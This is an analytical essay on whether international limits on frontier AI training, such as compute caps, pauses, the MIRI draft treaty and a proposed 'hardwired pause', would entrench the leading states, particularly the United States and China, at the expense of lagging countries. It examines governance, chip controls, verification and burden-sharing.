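# Binding limits on leading AI states and the charge that AI safety rules entrench them

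## The entrenchment charge and what restraint by leaders would have to achieve

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, with the United States in the lead. As these models have improved, researchers, company heads and some governments have called for international limits on their development, fearing that AI could escape human control or make it easier to build weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Their proposals range from capping the size of new models to physically destroying the hardware.

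The entrenchment charge is that binding limits on AI would freeze the ranking of states, because those ahead would keep what they have while latecomers would have to stop. Many of the critics who make this charge are in states that do not lead. Defenders of limits sometimes answer that the leading states should bind themselves first. The strength of that answer depends on what those states would give up, whether giving it up would narrow the gap, and how long they would keep their promise.

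### Compute, chips and weights

An AI model starts as an enormous set of numbers with more or less arbitrary values. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and the final numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Specialised chips do the arithmetic. Analysts often count the chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip, to compare data centres with different hardware.

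President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold at 10^26 operations (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100 chip, reaching that threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips.

Governments try to control compute because chips pass through customs and sit in large buildings, where they can be counted, while intentions are harder to track. Gupta and Reddie, both at the University of California, Berkeley, think the ease of counting chips has misled policymakers. They point out that Ukraine's military deploys models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. If they are right, a compute ceiling could keep latecomers from the best general-purpose AI while leaving much of the military danger in place.

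A training run uses up its compute, but the chips and weights remain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for managing AI rivalry between states, therefore treats both as things to secure, chips as an input and weights as an output.

### The charge, step by step

The image behind the charge comes from development economics, where Ha-Joon Chang (2002) borrowed Friedrich List's picture of rich countries that climb to the top and then remove the ladder, and made it the title of *Kicking Away the Ladder*. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

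1. International limits on AI stop activities that latecomers still need in order to catch up, such as large training runs and purchases of advanced chips.
2. The leading states have already carried out those activities, and they keep the results.
3. The leading states write the limits and enforce them.
4. So the limits preserve the ranking.

In September 2026, after a BRICS summit in New Delhi, Mithun MK (2026) argued in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that without wider access to AI, a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". He nevertheless wants a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the frontier companies, and he wants India to open talks about it with Washington and Beijing.

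The version of the charge circulating in China is harsher. Just after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, the state-run Global Times published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). It quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua on the American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

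Ma alleges bad faith, so evidence that the companies had really stopped something would count against him. Mithun MK's argument would still hold, because the hierarchy would freeze even if the leaders were sincere and did stop. His argument is harder to answer, and he has less of a stake in the outcome than a Chinese state newspaper does.

The entrenchment charge dates back to at least 2023, when Gruver-Barr and LaForge warned in *Minding the AI Power Gap* that pauses and attempts to contain the spread of models "could worsen power disparities", and that licences for AI models would favour large incumbents.

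The claim that limits block what latecomers need is truer of chips than of training runs. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* contrasts that figure with the limited resources of African states. A ceiling near the frontier would not stop such states from doing anything they could otherwise afford. Limits on chips affect much smaller projects. The American "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" of January 2025 gave trusted allies easy access to advanced chips, refused some countries outright and assigned quotas to others. Gupta and Reddie argue that such controls become a barrier to entry in the Global South and leave countries dependent on software and infrastructure rented from the North.

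The framework was an export control, which one state imposes on others, and a safety agreement need not take that form. But the two have been linked in practice. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the framework in the terms of the entrenchment charge, accusing the United States of depriving developing countries of their right to technological progress, according to Xinhua's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against U.S. AI restrictions*. Amodei's essay of September 2026 called both for a slowdown and for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Beijing's spokesman called that "fearmongering", according to AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Even if the safety worry is entirely genuine, it is understandable that a Chinese official would read the two proposals together as containment.

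There is little dispute that the leaders keep what they have built. A White House report puts the American share of the world's computing capacity at 74 per cent, according to Fortune, as cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Such holdings may also grow in value on their own. *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because developers feed its outputs back in as inputs, so a follower's lag becomes a structural gap. The record of Chinese developers is evidence against the strong form of this claim. JPMorgan analysts, quoted by Qi, judged that Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 had come close to the American frontier.

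Some of the best evidence about who writes the rules comes from the leaders themselves. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic writes that democracies must lead in AI, that the countries in front can shape the rules and norms, and that their present task is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restricts its own members' research but aims its nonproliferation measures primarily at states outside the agreement, beginning with export controls on chips. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues raise the possibility that great powers will supply AI safety through standards that mainly serve their own interests and preserve their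 technological advantages. Gruver-Barr and LaForge write that most of the debate in 2023 took place in countries with 1.3 billion inhabitants, while the 6.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries got little attention.

Still, the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. It needs a further assumption, that the limit costs the leaders no more than it costs everyone else. A limit that took something valuable from the leaders could narrow the gap even if the leaders had drafted every line of it. Restraint by leaders is an attempt to make that assumption false. (The charge also leaves open whether the danger is real. A limit might entrench the leaders and be worth having anyway, though latecomers would then want to know what they get for their consent.)

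### Four forms of restraint

Leaders could bind themselves in four ways, and these differ in whether they act on new activity or on existing holdings.

| Form | What the leader gives up | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | New training runs above a ceiling | Its chips, its existing weights, and all runs below the ceiling |
| Pause | Specified development, for a fixed or conditional period | Its chips and existing weights, and the ability to resume |
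| Verified compute limit | Computation beyond the limit, plus some secrecy | Its chips and existing weights, with inspectors watching the chips |
| Drawdown | Part of the holdings themselves, such as chips | The remainder, and the knowledge of how to rebuild |

A training cap and a pause restrict only new activity, and how much a leader's existing holdings shelter it from a cap is a large separate question. A verified compute limit also restricts new activity, but it affects existing chips too, because inspectors have to know where they are and what they are doing. It removes chips only if the ceiling is below what the leader already operates. A drawdown, by definition, reduces what the leader already holds. Its value to others depends on the reconstitution time, which is how long the leader would need to rebuild what it gave up. Model weights are poorly suited to a drawdown because they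 are easy to copy and it is hard to show that no copies remain.

The distinction between activity and holdings shows where each of the four limits acts, but how severely a limit would affect a leader has to be worked out case by case. Models go out of date quickly, so a long pause could set a leader back more than losing a tenth of its chips.

### Three tests

Three tests help to judge whether a particular act of restraint answers the charge.

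A limit passes the *sacrifice test* if it stops the leader from doing something it would otherwise do. A ceiling set above any training run that a company plans fails the test, and so does a pause that coincides with a wait for new hardware.

The position test is whether a limit changes the leader's position relative to other states. A narrower gap counts, even if the order of states stays the same. The result depends largely on who else has to obey the limit. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown confined to American companies would handicap the United States, while one that also bound China would freeze the race with the American lead in place.

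Restraint by one side alone can also fail this test if it is small enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post written to reassure Americans, starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. A lagging state could cite the same estimate to complain that such restraint would barely reduce the American lead. Amodei's proposal is harder to assess. Kumari reports him as saying that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, which would shrink the lead without ending it. Yet he also expects that the controls he wants on chips and on the theft of weights could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Together, the measures might well leave China further behind than before.

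Under the durability test, a lagging state must be able to count on the limit lasting, and recent American policy gives it little reason to. The Commerce Department issued the diffusion framework in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it. In December 2025 the administration authorised sales of high-end Nvidia chips to approved customers in China. According to The Indian Express, Washington ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to cut off foreign users from its newest models, and the curbs ended on July 1. All three were rules about what other countries could have, and some of the reversals helped those countries. But a government that changes its access rules this fast could also go back on a promise to restrain itself. States without nuclear weapons have had the same worry since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they promised not to acquire them and the nuclear-weapon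 states agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

An invented example shows how a limit can pass the sacrifice test and fail the position test. Arden leads in AI, and its largest training run so far used 10^27 operations. Belmar follows with 10^26. Without a treaty, each would do a training run ten times larger next year. The two sign a treaty under which no state may, in any year, use more than twice the compute of its own largest earlier run. Arden now trains at 2 × 10^27 operations instead of 10^28, giving up 80 per cent of its planned run, which is a real sacrifice. But Belmar has to stop at 2 × 10^26, so Arden's lead is still ten to one, as it was before the treaty and would have been without it.

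Measured in time, Belmar is worse off under the treaty. Without it, Belmar would have matched Arden's old record within a year. With it, Belmar passes that record only in the fourth year if it doubles its largest run annually. The delay comes from grandfathering, which ties each state's allowance to its past. A single ceiling of 10^27 for both states would have stopped Arden from increasing the size of its runs and let Belmar catch up in that respect, though not necessarily in others.

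### Two kinds of lagging state

Belmar resembles China, a close follower. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Qi cites, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, although Kumari, drawing on Fortune, describes American companies as still months ahead. A close follower like China gains a great deal from American restraint if it stays free to continue, but may end up worse off if it has to stop as well. According to the Brussels Times, Beijing also has reason to refuse joint restraint because China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, and would be accepting a limit just as that advantage began to matter.

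Most states are far from this position. Suppose the example includes a third country, Corin, whose largest run used 10^23 operations. Under the doubling rule, it would pass Arden's old record in the fourteenth year. The single ceiling would allow it to train at 10^27 operations immediately, but it has neither the chips nor the money to do so.

India is a similar case, though it is far larger and richer and has its own developers, whose models remain much smaller than those at the frontier. CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* reports that officials at India's technology ministry saw "no reason" to pause Indian research, since India is not at the frontier. Ravi Venkatesan, who heads an Indian policy institute, told CNA that India imports its frontier AI, and that restraint at home would slow Indian firms while foreign ones kept selling to Indian customers.

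For such states, China is one of the leaders. Hindustan Times' *Why the Sino-USA AI dialogue should matter to India* describes an American and Chinese duopoly and predicts that it will leave the Global South, excluding China, worse off. Mithun MK likewise warns against a pause that would preserve the lead of American *and* Chinese companies. So restraint by the United States alone could satisfy China but do very little for India. If China caught up as a result, India might get better terms from two equal suppliers than from a leader and a follower, but that would not make India a producer. This is presumably why Mithun MK asks for wider access, public-interest computing and systems in local languages alongside a pause.

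## The MIRI draft agreement: equal caps under a council of two

The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, sets the same ceiling for every state but gives a few of them far more say over how it works. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last for decades, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

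### The limits that bind everyone

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 operations. It also bans more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model, including any model that predates the agreement. Runs above 10^22 need approval in advance. Article V requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each state has 120 days to find its clusters, register them and move them into such facilities. After that it must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

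The limits on chips reinforce the limits on training. On optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner who stayed just under the reporting line could not reach the banned scale in any useful time. Larger clusters could reach it quickly, so Appendix D of the draft prioritizes them for monitoring.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Start of monitoring in Appendix D |
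|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column conflicts with Article V, which sets a single 120-day deadline. Scher and colleagues mention a staged timetable there only as an alternative. Under that timetable, the leaders' biggest data centres would come under inspection on the first day, while a small laboratory would have until the second year.

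The cap of 10^24 operations would restrict the leaders most. A company with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours of training a new model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, puts the number above 10^25 at about 30, starting with GPT-4. The cap would also restrict China, whose DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Among the three invented countries, it would limit Arden to a thousandth of its largest run and Belmar to a hundredth. Corin could still train a model with ten times the compute of its largest so far, if it could get the chips and the permission.

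So the draft easily passes the sacrifice test. Scher and colleagues write that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and they list this among its drawbacks, along with leaked secrets and losses to industry and financial markets. But "cedes" may overstate what lagging states would gain. An equal cap would stop the lead from growing, but American companies could keep running their existing models, and nobody else could train a new one on the same scale.

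Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. That treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft does not require its members to scrap working chips.

The lower thresholds affect states that are far from the frontier. MIRI compares a cluster at the reporting line to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory in São Paulo or Nairobi would never approach 10^24 operations, but it would need permission for any run that kept its chips busy for much more than a week. If its cluster was just over the line, it would probably also have to close its machine room. Appendix D lets data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are if they can be secured and monitored, but clusters below 1,000 have to move into larger facilities.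 The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues point out that cloud computing already works like this and do not think the arrangement too onerous. They may be right, but small owners would still bear most of the physical disruption.

### What the council controls

The governing body is an Executive Council whose members MIRI describes as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. The council sets policy and the budget, oversees the technical agency that coordinates the monitoring, and appoints that agency's head. It acts only by consensus, and each member can also veto the agency's decisions. The council may invite other states into its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but they get no vote. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join later, although either founder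 could keep a newcomer out.

Article IV bars any training run above 10^22 operations anywhere in the coalition until American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved it in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques from an approved list. Article IV sets no deadline for their answer, and a state disputing a refusal would have to go to the council, which is made up of the same two governments that send the inspectors.

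Washington and Beijing would have to accept the same treatment from each other. Letting the other's inspectors examine its companies' training code would be a large concession for either country. But Indian and Brazilian inspectors would have no say in approving an American training run. The technical agency also has to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members have no such right. American and Chinese officials may interview AI researchers and place auditors inside organisations that seem especially risky. Article VII gives secret work some protection by allowing inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter for national security. The two leading states presumably have the most of these facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if states thought it unfair.

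The rule on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected secret sites, is harder to defend. Any member can request one, but the council must approve it by consensus, after which the host state has 24 hours to grant access. If Brazil learned of hidden chips in Nevada, the United States could veto the inspection, because nothing in the text requires a council member to abstain when its own conduct is in question. It could also veto a ruling that it had broken the agreement. The United States could block China in the same way, but China would still have its own satellites and the agency's full data, while Brazil would have only what it could find out for itself.

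Chips can move fairly freely between members because Article VI presumes that the agency will approve such sales. Each transfer of chip-making equipment, however, needs the consent of the whole council, which weighs the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many, and that a country might join, build up an industry and then leave. The precaution makes sense, but it means that ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, could equip a factory in India only if both Washington and Beijing agreed. China is also a latecomer in this respect, since it would need American consent for its own purchases.

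The council may also limit the world's annual output of AI chips to what is needed to replace old ones and allow "modest expansion". This is meant to prevent stockpiling before a breakout, but a country that starts with few chips would have to compete for a small supply of new ones. Appendix B lists steps governments could take now, including ensuring that advanced chip development and supply chains "remain in a small group of countries". A critic could cite that step as an example of what Chang calls kicking away the ladder.

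States outside the agreement would fare worst. Under Article VI, the agency would by default refuse any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to them, and members would need permission to sell them other advanced chips, such as those in smartphones. Outside states could still rent monitored computing power from members over the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban this too. Scher and colleagues intend access to chips as a reward for joining. A country with no chip industry of its own would have very little access unless it accepted supervision.

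The council members carry one extra burden, because they alone fund the regular budget. Other members get the inspections without paying for them. This transfers money from the leaders, but the amount is probably small compared with the value of what they control. It also leaves other members without even the limited influence that comes from paying.

### Does power have to follow capability?

Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making power in the agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", since any AI agreement depends above all on the United States and China. They add that an agreement can adapt faster when only a few states must approve a change. They leave the council's final membership to negotiation, noting that other powerful states will join only if the terms suit their interests. Abecassis has described the coalition as a defensive military alliance like those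 that former rivals have formed against an urgent common threat.

The argument from capability is convincing on why the United States and China must both sign. A cap would fail if either country ignored it, and neither is likely to accept a council that could outvote it on national security. For a state that takes the danger seriously, a lopsided agreement might be much better than none. But needing both signatures does not justify requiring both governments to approve a modest training run in Kenya, or giving a suspected violator a veto over its own inspection.

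If council seats go to states that are capable in AI, a state should be able to earn one by catching up. Yet the agreement forbids the large training runs, and much of the research, that it would need to catch up. States' AI capabilities at signing would therefore determine who governs for as long as the halt lasts. A country might still win a seat through its hold on the supply chain, as the Netherlands could with ASML, but the controls on equipment make it harder for other countries to build such a position.

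Speed is a weaker defence of a council of two. When delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical agency can change the thresholds at once, and the change stands for thirty days before the council has to approve it. Emergency changes therefore don't have to wait for a council of any size. It is also not obvious that two rivals who must agree on everything would decide faster than a larger body that votes by majority, and a proposal fails if the two deadlock.

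An earlier version of the plan had a larger council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and the same 16-chip line. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states from different regions. A majority can order a challenge inspection, even on a leading AI state's territory. A conference in which every member has one vote sets the policy and the budget, and all members pay. A training run can go ahead if the agency neither answers the request nor asks for more time within 30 days. Any state can propose or block an amendment.

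Since the same cap can exist under such different institutions, the entrenchment charge applies much more to how the MIRI draft is governed than to the caps it sets. The two-member version presumably has a better chance of winning over Washington and Beijing. A lagging state would have to give up its vote for that better chance, and could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed route to a seat or an inspection rule that gives the accused no veto.

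The veto does help on the durability test, because a new president in Washington could not loosen the cap without Beijing's agreement. Scher and colleagues count this resistance to short-term pressure as a strength. The danger for a lagging state is that the two governments agree. If both decided that a large training run was now safe, they could amend the agreement by themselves or let the technical agency grant an exemption. Other members could send recommendations, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years.

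### Who has to move first

The limits on research look heaviest for the leading states. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to train AI outside monitored facilities. It does not restrict applied research in areas such as medicine and climate modelling, where countries without a frontier developer may have the most to gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and the companies they counted are American and Chinese.

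But more efficient training is also how a country with few chips catches up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^24 in a little over four years, and would fit under the ceiling. They want to stop this decline because dangerous models would otherwise eventually run on hardware too common to monitor. The safety case is strong if one accepts their view of the risk, but the latecomer still loses its cheapest way to reach the frontier after the leaders have already reached it.

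Article XV lets any state leave with 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment, under the supervision of the technical agency and the council. This would be a severe penalty for the United States, which has more to hand over than anyone else. It is unclear whether anyone could impose it, since China would be the only other council member and the United States would presumably keep its own seat until the year was up.

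Scher and colleagues recognise the weakness, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, or moving key facilities to third countries that could confiscate them. Moving facilities would give a lagging state real leverage over a leader. They leave both measures out of the draft agreement, preferring minimal deterrence.

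Under Article XII, on "protective actions", any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize the chips or strike the hardware. The action must be a last resort and proportionate to the threat. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards. Every member has the same right, but few could use it against the United States or China.

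Article II, which contains the definitions, presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, and the article on force covers states that never signed. Members could therefore consider it lawful to use force against a non-member for training a model smaller than one DeepSeek had released before the draft existed.

Appendix C describes a hypothetical path to the full agreement, which Scher and colleagues do not go so far as to recommend. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and begin tracking AI hardware. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Other countries begin to make voluntary disclosures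 and get some of the benefits of AI through shared resources, which reduces their need for fully independent programmes. A government that wants an independent programme may not see this as a benefit. In the third stage, the two leading countries lead the negotiations and test the inspection methods. The ban on large training runs takes effect only in the fourth stage, for all members at once.

On this path the leaders open up before others do, but they keep training. Scher and colleagues do not ask them to accept the cap first, because they think an American pause would last only until a Chinese company caught up, perhaps six months later, and a joint pause without global enforcement would fail within a couple of years. Restrictions on others could come before the cap. Appendix B proposes steps for today that include tighter controls to keep chips and know-how from "groups of concern" and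 an effort to keep the supply chain in a few countries. A state hoping to build its own chip industry could therefore be held back well before the United States or China had to cancel a training run.

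## How other AI treaty proposals divide the burden

Several other groups have published plans for an international limit on AI, and they disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which set a numerical limit on the size of a training run. The MIRI draft sets the lowest limit, 10^24 operations. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), who propose a global "pause button", would cap training at 10^25. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, both allow runs of up to 10^27 and require a licence above 10^25.

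A high ceiling can help a state close behind the leader more than a low one would. In the earlier example, Arden's largest run so far used 10^27 operations and Belmar's used 10^26. Under a ceiling of 10^25, Arden would be limited to a hundredth of its record and Belmar to a tenth, so Belmar could not repeat what Arden had already done. Under a ceiling of 10^27, Arden would give up only runs larger than its record, and Belmar could draw level. The low ceiling requires a bigger sacrifice from the leader, and it is safer if smaller models are already dangerous. Neither ceiling helps Corin much, because it cannot afford runs near either limit.

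Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* also limit how fast hardware may compute. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second, so Aguirre's limit of 10^20 corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running at full speed, and the limit of 10^19 in *A Narrow Path* to about 10,000. The largest clusters are mostly in the leading states, so a speed limit would affect hardware those states already own. They could presumably keep the chips by splitting up the clusters.

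The conditional treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 would restrict the leading AI states less. Companies could keep developing AI above a compute threshold if they passed audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, could pause the work if the risks became unacceptable. A country without such an institute would presumably have little say over when a pause began.

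Two further plans would take away things the leading states already have. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would make it illegal even to possess a model above the cap. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) describes a "hardwired pause", which Krueger and a team of 26 researchers worked out in autumn 2026. This pause would gradually remove the chips that can train new models.

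The table compares these plans with the MIRI draft. Koopmanschap and Barten covered technical controls but not institutions. A dash marks a point that their comparison does not settle.

| Proposal | Who must obey, and the limit | Who decides, inspects and pays | Existing chips | What lagging states receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | All members; no training above 10^24 | The United States and China decide, send inspectors and fund the regular budget | Stay in use in monitored facilities | Inspections free of charge; supervised access to chips |
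| Miotti (2023) | All parties; no development, possession or use above 10^24 | A yearly conference, later an agency; inspections still to negotiate; no rule on payment | Stay in use; states report large concentrations | A promise to work on sharing benefits |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | One ceiling, 10^25 | Inspectors on site, with cameras | Stay in use under licences built into the chips' software | – |
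| Aguirre | One ceiling, 10^27; licences above 10^25 | An authority approves runs in advance; developers prove cryptographically what they trained | Stay in use, with a location register and shut-off switches | – |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developers above a compute threshold, who must pass audits | A network of AI safety institutes | – | – |
| Hardwired pause | The United States and China, and others that join; no frontier training for about ten years | Each side verifies the other | Monitoring first, then a phase-out | Use of approved models; possibly shared research sites |

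Each of these plans sets the same limit on training for the leaders as for everyone else, but the limit restricts the leaders more because they train the largest models and own the most chips. The MIRI draft comes closest to giving the leaders an extra duty, because only the council members pay the regular budget and its optional timetable would start inspections with the biggest clusters.

### The 2023 treaty text and Article VI

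Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote the 2023 treaty with Akash Wasil and borrowed some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article II, each party prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 operations, whether civilian or military. GPT-4, released that March, had taken more than 10^25 operations to train, so on a literal reading OpenAI would have had to stop selling it and delete it.

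Miotti's text would ban the use of existing models above its ceiling, so the leader would lose its best product as soon as the treaty applied to it. Customers in other countries would lose it too, because the ban also covers them. The MIRI draft has the same ceiling but would let American companies keep running the models they had already trained.

Enforcing the ban on possession would be difficult. Under Article V, states report their own large concentrations of advanced chips, and the parties agree that checks must be able to show whether anyone is using the chips to develop a banned model. Miotti gives no procedure for finding copies of weights, and a company could keep a copy on a few ordinary disks. A leader could therefore cheat on this ban more easily than on any other part of the treaty, though it is the strongest part from a latecomer's point of view.

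The text has a second threshold at 10^21 operations, above which developers must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would exceed that threshold in less than a day. The rule would therefore cover many university projects, and an audit costs a small laboratory proportionally more than it costs OpenAI. But each government would regulate its own developers, so a laboratory in Nairobi would answer to Kenyan officials and would not have to wait for approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

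Much of the rest of the treaty consists of promises to negotiate. The parties would still have to agree on visits by independent evaluators and on the international agency that is supposed to enforce the treaty. Under Article IX, they would also "pursue in good faith negotiations on effective measures" to end an AI arms race and prevent any future one.

Miotti's version is plainly modeled on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That article requires each party to negotiate "in good faith on effective measures" for ending the nuclear arms race, and to do so "at an early date". It also commits parties to negotiate on nuclear disarmament and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament under international control. Miotti's version has no equivalent of "at an early date" or of the disarmament commitments.

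Those omissions matter less than they seem to, because Miotti's ban on possession applies to every party from the start. If the talks on an arms race failed, the United States would still be under the same ceiling as every other party. Article VI, by contrast, was the main promise that the inequality between the nuclear-weapon states and everyone else would end. If its negotiations failed, those states would keep their weapons, which is roughly what their critics say has happened.

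The promise on benefits is weaker. Under Article VII of Miotti's text, the parties undertake to collaborate in good faith to establish measures that bring the benefits of safe AI to the whole world. They don't have to share anything until they agree on those measures, and the article sets no amount or deadline. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is somewhat firmer, because it recognises a right to take part in the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. A state signing Miotti's text would accept the ceiling at once but get its share of the benefits only if later talks succeeded.

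The future agency might also change the bargain. It would do its own research on very powerful AI and adjust both thresholds, and it could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. A say in running the agency would therefore matter a great deal, but Miotti leaves the voting rules to the negotiators.

### The hardwired pause

Running a trained model to answer questions, called inference, takes a narrower set of operations than training. The hardwired pause depends on that difference. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations training needs. Krueger argues that such chips could not advance the frontier even if stolen or smuggled abroad.

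William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, two of the researchers behind the plan, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Holliday says the pause would last perhaps ten years. Inference-only chips would take time to produce, so governments would register existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so. Holliday says the United States could also pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining.

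In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an essay that Mint carried in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that existing training chips would be phased out once production of inference-only chips ramps up. They set no calendar date. Each country would keep the training chips it had until the phase-out.

Most of the chips to be phased out are American, and Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A completed phase-out would remove an American advantage that cost hundreds of billions of dollars to build. This is the only plan in the table that would draw down chips, and it easily passes the sacrifice test.

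The order in which chips are retired could matter as much as the total. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Suppose Arden has a million chips of that kind and Belmar has 110,000, and both retire them at the same percentage rate. Belmar would fall below 100,000 after retiring a tenth of its stock, while Arden would stay above that level until it had retired nine-tenths. For most of the phase-out, only Arden could break the agreement and train another model like Astra.

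Belmar would be safer if Arden first came down to 110,000 chips and the two then continued together. The leader would then have a stricter duty in timing, if not in the final result. The essay by Eichengreen and colleagues does not specify an order for the cuts, so a lagging state would have to raise this in the negotiations.

Verification poses a similar problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips that companies have already sold, because only a few factories make them. The plan's halt in production, which mainly hurts countries that have yet to buy their chips, is therefore easier to enforce than its phase-out, which mainly hurts the leaders. If the halt worked and the phase-out did not, the old training chips would become irreplaceable, and the United States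 would own most of them.

Krueger reports that governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, so the missing 0.1 per cent would be about 20,000 chips, far too few to train an Astra in any reasonable time. But Epoch traced only 15.7 million chips to an owning company from public data, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for even after more work. They also could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

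The two estimates measure slightly different things. Krueger's is about what governments could achieve, and governments can use tax records and spies as well as satellite images. Fithian points out that American businesses have a strong reason to declare expensive equipment, since otherwise they lose the tax savings. That argument seems good for ordinary owners in the United States, but less reassuring for a government that wants to hide its own chips. Fithian also says the tools for verifying how chips are used still need work.

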